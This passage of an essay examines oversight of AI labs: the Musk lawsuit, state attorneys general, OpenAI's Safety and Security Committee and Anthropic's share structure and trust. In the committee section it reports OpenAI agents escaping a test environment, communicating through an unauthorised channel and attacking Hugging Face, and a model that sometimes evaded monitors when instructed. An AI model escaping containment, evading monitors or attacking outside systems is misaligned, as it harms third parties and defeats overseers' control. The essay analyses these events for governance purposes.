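The verdict form in The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken it, or whether either man owed the charity anything. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the case set "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Gonzalez Rogers suggested the appeal would be difficult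 because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. Even if Musk won, the case would probably go to another trial, with the main questions still undecided.

The attorneys general have more time to sue than Musk did. California's Government Code gives the state ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, and Bonta reserved all his rights in the October 2025 agreement. He or a successor could still raise much of what the jury never decided. But his office agreed not to object to the restructuring, so it would be in an awkward position if it challenged the deal itself, unless it could show that OpenAI had misled it.

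### The delayed share listing

Critics think that is what happened. In May 2026, while the trial was under way, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. The coalition argued that evidence from the trial suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts, and it wanted an independent valuation of the charity's assets before the company sold shares to the public. Lia Russell of the Sacramento Bee reported that the coalition also asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip maker Cerebras as self-dealing. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed the $20 billion contract about two months after the October agreement, and Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras.

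In June, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for an IPO (AP, 2026). Within days, news emerged that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection, but not over the charity (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Two members of the coalition, Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), wrote in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation of its own.

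The listing has not reopened the October 2025 terms so far, and it need not. The company can sell ordinary shares while the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and that alone does not require 21 days' notice. But a listing could weaken the Foundation's control. Under the company's charter, a two-thirds vote of stockholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. While the Foundation owns 26% of the shares, and if each share has one vote, about 90% of the other shares would have to vote together to remove a director against its wishes. As Aguilar and Bracy point out, the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still appoint the directors through Class N. If it did, any two-thirds majority could dismiss a third of the board every year. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors could not install their own people, but they could put strong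 pressure on a director who kept voting against profit.

The attorneys general still have time to ask for changes before OpenAI goes public. In September Altman postponed the listing to 2027, saying it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By 1 December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027 and had cut the amount it hoped to raise privately before then, because investors were less keen than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The attorneys general probably have the most leverage now, because a public objection could spoil the sale and OpenAI will need less from them once its shares are trading.

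### How strong an enforcer?

OpenAI's retreat in 2025 is the best evidence that attorneys general are the strongest outside enforcers a charity's board is likely to face. The two attorneys general preserved the charity's power to choose the company's directors without going to trial, while Musk went to trial and won nothing. The attorneys general also had no shares in OpenAI and no competing company.

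Attorneys general have few staff to oversee charities, though. In *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, Lott and colleagues (2016) counted fewer than 400 full-time staff across all the states' charity offices. Jennings got round this by hiring Moelis and outside lawyers. California can now charge the Foundation for experts, but only to review the few transactions that require notice. For everything else, California's office has to rely largely on what OpenAI tells it.

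If an allegation in the lawsuit Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 is true, his office's right to quarterly meetings was of little use when the office most needed information. In July, experimental OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the state's investigation and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told reporters that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

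Bonta named the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company, but he sued under public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which apply to businesses generally. Not For Private Gain (2026) had argued in September that OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general covered the decisions that led to the attack, and that the nonprofit was accountable for them. A claim under charity law would have been about the conduct of the Foundation's directors. The nuisance claim may be easier to win because the state does not have to prove that any director was disloyal or careless, but for the same reason the case may never establish whether the board did its job.

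Bonta and Jennings are also elected politicians, and most of humanity cannot vote in California or Delaware. Fisher was concerned for the town of Hershey, and the first term of California's agreement similarly keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed that commitment alongside charitable assets and safety. His approval came after "a heavy lobbying campaign", according to the Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025). A company that can threaten to leave a state has bargaining power there, though this does not show that Bonta traded safety for jobs.

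OpenAI and California can also end their agreement at any time by mutual written consent, without a judge's approval or a public hearing. A later attorney general who was friendlier to OpenAI, or more worried that it would move to Texas, could agree to end it. Delaware's separate terms offer some protection, because OpenAI would have to persuade both states.

Attorneys general are slow, too. Jennings took more than a year to review the restructuring, whereas OpenAI's directors lost their fight with Altman in five days. Even a fast attorney general could not have made the staff work for Emmett Shear. Charity law also covers only charities, so if a government agency or a body set up by treaty were the only developer of AGI, no state attorney general would have this power over its board.

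## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2025

The attorneys general meet OpenAI's managers only a few times a year, so the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board does most of the supervision. The committee can halt a release, which is a much milder remedy than firing the chief executive, Sam Altman, as the directors did in November 2023. Halting a release leaves everyone in their jobs, so staff and investors have less reason to revolt.

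### The committee's powers

OpenAI's board set up the committee in May 2024 to advise it on safety. OpenAI (2024) named Taylor as chair and D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman as the other members, so the chief executive was helping to review his own safety practices. Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, joined in June. OpenAI later made the committee an independent oversight body without Altman. The Decoder reported that Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and that D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on.

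Under the October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general, the committee reviews the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and it can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. Kolter may observe meetings of the company's board but has no vote. The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

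The extent of these powers is unclear. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published the contract that grants the approval right, or the resolution in which the nonprofit's board defined the committee's authority. OpenAI also has not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. The campaign asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and whether its contractual rights will survive a stock market listing. The Foundation's board could presumably rewrite its resolution, within the limits of the agreements with the two states.

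### Two requests for delay

Most of what the public knows about the committee's record comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, and this had also delayed a model. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

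This is encouraging, and even Not For Private Gain counts the commitment on halting releases as met. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long. A three-month delay to its main model could cost the company far more than a two-week delay to a minor product. The requests Kolter described were also ones that the leadership accepted, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if the committee ordered a halt and the chief executive was determined to go ahead.

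### The summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the committee's access to information more than its power to stop a release.

OpenAI had warnings well before the attack. In late May a team there saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel, and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test that later led to the attack, but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an internal system to fail, but OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing within days. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

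The first public sign of the committee's involvement came on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls. Three days later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. OpenAI has not said whether the committee heard about any of the warnings in May and June, or whether it had a say in the decision to resume testing.

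The committee may have heard nothing because senior managers did not know either. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July failure were unaware of the unauthorised channel the team had noticed in May. This differs from managers hiding bad news from a board, as happened at some other companies, but it leaves the directors just as uninformed.

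The committee's part-time directors could have asked which tests the company was monitoring, though it would be unfair to expect them to catch every odd result in a laboratory. OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on the tests in question. The company later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This gap in monitoring was part of OpenAI's regular safety practice, which the committee has the right to review. The committee's minutes from the first half of 2026 would show whether anyone asked about it.

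The power to halt a release would not have helped much, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee could perhaps have required other safeguards, since its remit includes development. Whether it can order the company to stop a training run or an internal test may depend on the unpublished contract. This matters for AGI because a developer could use a dangerous model in its own research for months before releasing it.

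After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It described these as the company's own measures and has not said whether the committee ordered them, approved them or only heard about them. It also promised clearer rules on which staff can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A committee of part-time directors could never act that fast. It would contribute most by making sure that such rules exist and that nobody suffers for using them.

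OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to investigate how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July, so their report did not cover how the company had handled the warnings in May and June. OpenAI's internal review covered those months, but the committee that oversaw the review may itself have missed something. Someone outside the company and the Foundation would be better placed to judge the committee's part.

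### The release of Astra

The committee soon faced another major decision. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It released Astra on 3 September, six weeks after disclosing its role in the Hugging Face attack.

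OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity. The company reported that Astra was better aligned with its developers' intentions than its predecessor and had much stronger protections against misuse. But its reasoning was harder to monitor. When researchers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

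Kolter's testimony implies that the committee reviews models before release, so it presumably allowed this one. That may well have been reasonable given the new safeguards, but the overview does not mention the committee. A short statement of what the directors asked for and what they received before agreeing would reveal more about their independence than Kolter's two unnamed delays.

The committee also needs criteria for when to use its stop power. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for not updating the framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. The framework did not reflect the division between the Foundation and the company, or the committee's power to require safeguards. It also left safeguards for models at the critical level to a later update,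 which was supposed to come before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before the update, and OpenAI then worked out its protections as it went along.

OpenAI had said on 18 August that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework, and to its credit, it slowed its training in the meantime. But if the criteria are still unwritten when a model is nearly ready, the directors have no standard to hold the managers to and have to argue with people who know far more about the model than they do.

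In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new policy, but Not For Private Gain finds it narrower than the older framework because it applies mostly to models that outsiders can use, while the older one also covers models deployed inside the company. The committee may therefore be the main check on OpenAI's internal models where the legally enforceable policy is weakest.

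### Who is on the committee, and who works for it

Kolter and Christiano are the only directors who sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, so any other member of the committee must sit on both. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still on the committee, three of its five members sit on both boards.

This overlap is less of a legal problem for safety than for most other decisions, because the company's directors may consider only the mission on safety matters too. It may also help the committee, since members who attend the company's board meetings hear about its plans early. But people who have spent months approving budgets and a launch date may be reluctant to halt the launch. Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.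 According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Taylor's company, Sierra, is an OpenAI partner.

The shortage of staff is probably the more serious weakness. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help the committee oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. In September 2026 the Foundation still had no chief executive. When Taylor was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He may have been talking only about research, but the description was odd because the nonprofit's committee can overrule the company on safety.

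The Foundation could easily afford a dozen engineers who reported to Kolter. It owns a stake worth close to $200 billion and planned in March to spend at least $1 billion within a year. The engineers could read test results themselves and tell the directors which questions to ask. Without them, the committee depends largely on the managers it is supposed to check. OpenAI has not published its agreement to provide the Foundation with staff and services, so the committee may have more help than outsiders can see.

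On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. These organisations could become the committee's best independent source of information, provided they can report worrying findings directly to Kolter without first clearing them with management.

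The committee's other possible source is OpenAI's own employees. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, two of whom had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the committee and two other oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They said they had acted within the company's norms and denied leaking information to the press. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

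The three have an interest in defending their conduct, and OpenAI may have had good grounds to dismiss them. But even a justified dismissal can make others less willing to report problems if they do not understand the reasons. The committee could reduce that risk by giving staff a confidential channel for contacting it and by reviewing the dismissal of anyone who had used that channel.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

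Christiano joined the committee and the Foundation's board six days after Astra's release. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government on testing advanced models. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said people who challenge prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance. *OpenAI Report Card* suspects the appointment was a public relations move, because OpenAI was under heavy criticism and its deadline for a second nonprofit-only director was near.

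Both explanations could be true, and a company that wanted only a reassuring name would be unlikely to choose Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, stressing that these were rough personal estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices.

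He makes it harder for managers to mislead the committee, because he can understand a technical report and notice what it omits. But he has only one vote, and he cannot do the work of a whole staff. He mainly fears that AI systems will take over AI research and improve very quickly. This could happen inside a company before it releases anything, so he may need the committee to have power over training and internal use as well as releases. He can resign only once, but doing so and giving his reasons would put considerable pressure on OpenAI.

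### The missing annual report

OpenAI's company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026 but does not appear to have come out by early December.

Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to explain in the report what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack, when it had delayed releases, and what staff and budget it had. OpenAI could answer most of this without revealing anything useful to a competitor or a hacker. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can currently verify very little about his committee.

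## Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

At OpenAI, the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, splits that power. A trust picks most of the directors, the founders pick the rest, and employees can vote on a few questions. This arrangement took its present form when Anthropic went public in November 2026, three years after OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $94 billion in total, according to Anthropic (2026).

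### Five classes of stock

The table follows Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus that the company filed in October.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors, four of seven | None |
| F | The seven founders jointly (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors | None |
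| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | None |
| A | The public and other investors, including the founders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has seats for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, as the newsletter Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Their influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice.

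The founders hold their share through Founder LLC. Its members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who chairs the board; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of the seven can decide how to vote the share, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

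Class F separates control from ownership almost completely. Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep the same say over the controlling vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80%. Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute the 50.1% vote. Anthropic warned buyers that they would generally be unable to affect any stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

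The Class F share has no fixed end date, but it lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. Class A stockholders would then fill the three seats the founders now control. They could not fill all three at once, because the board would split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The trust's share never expires, so the trust would still choose the majority of the board.

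### Who would win a fight over the chief executive?

Suppose the trust has filled its four board seats. Three of its directors want to dismiss the chief executive, but the fourth sides with the three directors the founders elected, and the motion fails four to three. The trustees decide to replace the fourth director, and the founders object.

1. The trustees vote their Class T share to remove the director and elect someone else. The founders' 50.1% does not count here, because Class F has no vote on the trust's directors.
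2. The board's nominating committee looks at the change. It can refuse certain appointments and removals and send them to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei sits on this committee. If the change is not one that the committee may refuse, or if the committee lets it through, the new director takes the seat.
3. If the committee refuses, employees vote their Class E stock. The founders have none. If the employees side with the founders, the old director stays, and so does the chief executive. If they side with the trust, the replacement goes ahead.
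4. The new board votes four to three to dismiss the chief executive. The founders can replace their own three directors, but those three were already on their side.
5. The managers and staff decide whether to work for the successor.

On paper, the founders cannot save the chief executive alone, but they may be able to do it with the employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The trust is much stronger if its four directors already agree, because the board can then dismiss the chief executive by a simple vote, and neither the committee nor the employees have to approve a new director. The trustees' most important decisions may therefore be the ordinary appointments they make years before any dispute.

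Daniela Amodei can sit on the nominating committee because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle a listed company's nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies", a category meant for companies with a dominant owner. Anthropic falls into that category because of the trust's power over the board, and it used the exemption to give her the place, KSL reported. A founder therefore has a role in checking the trust, which is supposed to be independent of the founders.

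The employee vote turns something like the 2023 OpenAI staff letter into a formal step. This helps the trustees because they might learn how staff feel before dismissing a chief executive, whereas OpenAI's directors found out only after dismissing Altman. If the trustees won the vote, a new chief executive could cite the result when asking managers to stay.

But a vote takes time, and Anthropic could hardly keep it secret from thousands of people while its shares were trading. The chief executive would have days or weeks to campaign, a risk that OpenAI's directors avoided by giving Altman no warning.

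Employees would also have a personal stake in the decision. Their Class E stock carries no economic rights, but many presumably own other shares that could fall sharply in value if the founders left. They might still vote against the founders over a serious safety problem, especially if colleagues had seen it for themselves. Their votes would probably depend a good deal on what they knew. Employees who had read an internal safety report could make a better decision than outside investors, but those who had heard only the chief executive's account would be in much the same position as OpenAI's staff in 2023.

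### The trust since 2023

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 to supplement its status as a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who worked on the design, explains that the trust would elect a growing number of directors. Under an earlier version of the charter, it would get its full share of seats, a majority, in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had reportedly raised more than twice that sum by November 2024, so the trust could perhaps have had its majority by mid-2025.

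The trust moved more slowly than that. It appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. On 14 April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's directors now held a majority of the board. Outsiders could not easily check this, because Anthropic had not said who appointed Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official who joined the board in February. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first counted Liddell as the trust's fourth director, then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes Liddell's appointment to the trust by elimination.

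The trust's majority lasted less than six weeks. Kreps left the board on 22 May, leaving three directors from the trust and three others, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have decided an evenly split vote on, say, the release of a model, though presumably not one on his own dismissal. The trust brought this weakness on itself, since it had the power to fill the seat.

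The trust has also struggled to keep its seats filled. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees and now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, left in 2024 for a government job. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Stubbs's appointment in October filled one of two open seats. The trust then had four members: Stubbs; Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive and the chair; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

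Cuéllar's move weakens the claim that trustees are financially disinterested. A trustee with no shares in Anthropic can still hope for a well-paid job there, which gives them a reason not to annoy the people who could offer it. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar held back for this reason. But the trust is meant to be independent of the managers, and barring trustees from working for the company for, say, three years after they leave would remove the temptation with few drawbacks.

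### Releases and the commitment to pause

The trustees receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before Anthropic releases it. There is no public record of them delaying a release. That is even less evidence than there is for OpenAI's safety committee, whose chair has testified to two requests for delay.

Accounts of the trust's direct powers differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German translation, describes a trust that can block important decisions on undisclosed terms. loops found a milder power in the charter before the listing, which required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, presumably so that the trust could act through its directors. Both accounts could be accurate if the undisclosed terms gave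 the trust more power than the charter did.

It is also unclear who decides on a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on this. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members were Narasimhan and Liddell at the time of the October filing. By contrast, OpenAI's agreement with California expressly allows OpenAI's safety committee to halt a release.

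In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models. Anthropic consults the trustees, whose role is to protect its mission, on changes to its safety policy. But the board approves those changes, and by Anthropic's account the directors chosen by the trust were not yet a majority. Any advice the trustees gave on this change does not seem to be public. They may have agreed with it, since a pause by one company could hand the lead to less careful rivals. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus, which treats slowing the frontier as a task for the whole industry. A single AGI developer would have no rivals, so its trustees would have much less reason to accept that argument.

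### Can investors still end the trust?

When Anthropic created the trust, it allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the percentage required. Anthropic called the provision a failsafe for an experimental design. Critics saw it as a way for investors to get rid of the trust when it became inconvenient.

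The charter in force just before the listing had no such override. loops found that turning the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes, and concluded that any power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement. Neither that agreement nor a related voting agreement was public in early October. The trust is apparently a party to the voting agreement, which might limit whom the trust can appoint.

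Since the listing, outside investors cannot end the trust through a general stockholder vote that the founders oppose, because the founders have more votes than all the Class A stock combined. If the failsafe still exists and is decided by general votes, the founders can veto its use.

The same 50.1% also makes it easier for the founders to use the failsafe themselves. If the threshold were two-thirds of general votes, they would need only a third of the Class A votes to join them. At 75% they would need half, and at 85% about 70%. Their own Class A shares, roughly 240 million each, would supply part of that. The listing has therefore protected the trust against investors acting alone but made it more vulnerable to investors and founders acting together. Counting each class separately would protect the trust better, because the founders' one share could not then make up for missing Class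 A votes.

Anthropic has planned for the trust's share to disappear or change hands, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reported that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But without the trust, they would no longer answer to anyone whose main job was to make sure they did.

### Is the division of power a good idea?

The best argument for the design is that no group can easily take over the company by itself. Investors cannot vote out a director who gives up profit for safety. The founders control only three seats, and a trust that wanted to install reckless or incompetent directors might have to win over the staff. Frazier, whom Stokel-Walker asked to assess the arrangements, called them "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we’ve seen", though he also thought that relying on five people's character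 was something of a gamble. Several parties must agree to change the structure, which makes it harder to rewrite during a crisis.

The listing also gave more people the right to sue over how the directors balance profit against the public benefit, because a stake of $2 million, about 24,000 shares at the offering price, is now enough. However, stockholders may be more likely to complain about too much caution than too little.

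These checks work only if the groups judge independently, and there is reason to doubt they would. The founders hired many of the employees or the managers who hired them, and Frazier noted that the founders helped select the first trustees. If the founders were taking excessive risks, the employees might well trust them more than a trustee they had never met. Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true today, but Class F could last for decades, and stockholders cannot withdraw it if the founders change their minds about the mission.

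Secrecy makes the trust harder to judge. Trustees who choose their own successors face no election, so publishing the terms under which they serve is one of the few ways to hold them to account. If the terms had been published, investors, employees and the public would also have known, before a dispute began, what the trust could do.

The trustees' expertise is a more debatable weakness. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks designed for good governance rather than AI safety, and Kingston worries that nobody on it specialises in keeping AI under human control. Stubbs, an experimental physicist who has joined since then, should be able to question a technical report. Bernanke has endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the danger of superhuman AI, so a lack of concern may not be the problem. The trustees mainly choose directors, and Bernanke could be good at that, having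 led a central bank through a financial crisis. But before trying to replace a director over a safety dispute, the trustees would have to decide whether the chief executive or the critics were right about the model. At least one trustee ought to be able to judge that without relying on Anthropic's managers to explain the evidence.

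## Ben & Jerry's and Unilever: an independent board overridden by its owner

No public dispute has yet tested Anthropic's trust. Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice-cream maker, also had directors its investors could not choose, and those directors have been fighting the company's owners since 2021.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and made political campaigning part of the business. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. In April 2000 it agreed to sell itself to the consumer-goods company Unilever for $326 million (Clark, 2000, *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Buyout Keeps Activism Intact*). To secure the deal, Unilever promised to put an independent board in charge of the company's social mission.

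### Who decided what

Under the merger agreement, reproduced in Law Insider's *Exhibit (2)(b)*, Unilever chose two of the eleven directors, one of whom was the chief executive. Seven "Class I" seats went at first to members of the old board, and an outside firm, Meadowbrook Lane, filled the remaining two. Each of these two groups then picked its own successors. As the only stockholder, Unilever had to elect whomever they picked, and could remove a director from either group only if a majority of that group asked in writing.

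| Decision | Who had the last word |
|---|---|
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| New products, product standards, marketing, use of the trademark | The chief executive, unless most directors reasonably found that a step would damage the brand's integrity |
| Hiring, paying and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| Annual business plan | Unilever, if it and the board could not agree |
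| Donations | The board divided them up, but after ten years Unilever could object to the charity's performance |
| Everything else | Unilever |

The directors also set the part of senior managers' bonuses that depended on social performance, but every employee answered to a chief executive whom Unilever could replace.

For two decades Unilever and the board kept their quarrels private. The board says it stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. Unilever's lawyer once said of the arrangement, "It isn’t like Unilever can run out the clock," according to a brief the former directors filed in their current lawsuit, Ben & Jerry’s Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

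### The Israeli licence

Since the late 1980s an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had held a licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. Zinger could hardly comply, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on their location.

On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence at the end of 2022. It added that it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". According to Fried and Reiter, the chief executive had inserted that sentence against the board's wishes, and the directors told NBC that it did not reflect their position.

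More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or dealing with companies that boycott Israel. At least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund held $111 million of its stock. Zinger sued in the United States, and customers brought class actions in Israel. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, who was buying Unilever shares, urged its chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and Jope announced his retirement that September.

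By then Unilever had already undone the decision by settling with Zinger in June 2022. The settlement gave him the Hebrew and Arabic brand rights and everything else he needed to keep selling in Israel and the territories indefinitely. His licence still had six months to run, so the boycott never took effect. Fortune (2022) reported that the directors voted five to two to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against, and that Unilever replied that the deal had already closed. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority. It also agreed to provide $5 million for human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. A later amendment added $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers.

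### How Magnum emptied the board

In November 2024, less than two years after the earlier dispute ended, the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked four calls for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board, as Fortune (2024) reported. The board also complained that Unilever had rejected Mittal's choice of charities, though an arbitrator had already found one such rejection reasonable.

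The next dispute was over the chief executive, David Stever, who had worked at Ben & Jerry's for more than 30 years. The former directors allege that Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice-cream business, told him in February 2024 to fix his board: "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don’t change." They also say Unilever gave them four days in March 2025 to respond to its plan to replace him. Unilever says Stever resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Even on the directors' account, Unilever only had to consult them properly, and they had no vote on whether he stayed.

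In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, saying the trustees had resisted basic oversight. The former directors say that an audit found no wrongdoing and that Unilever never handed over the report.

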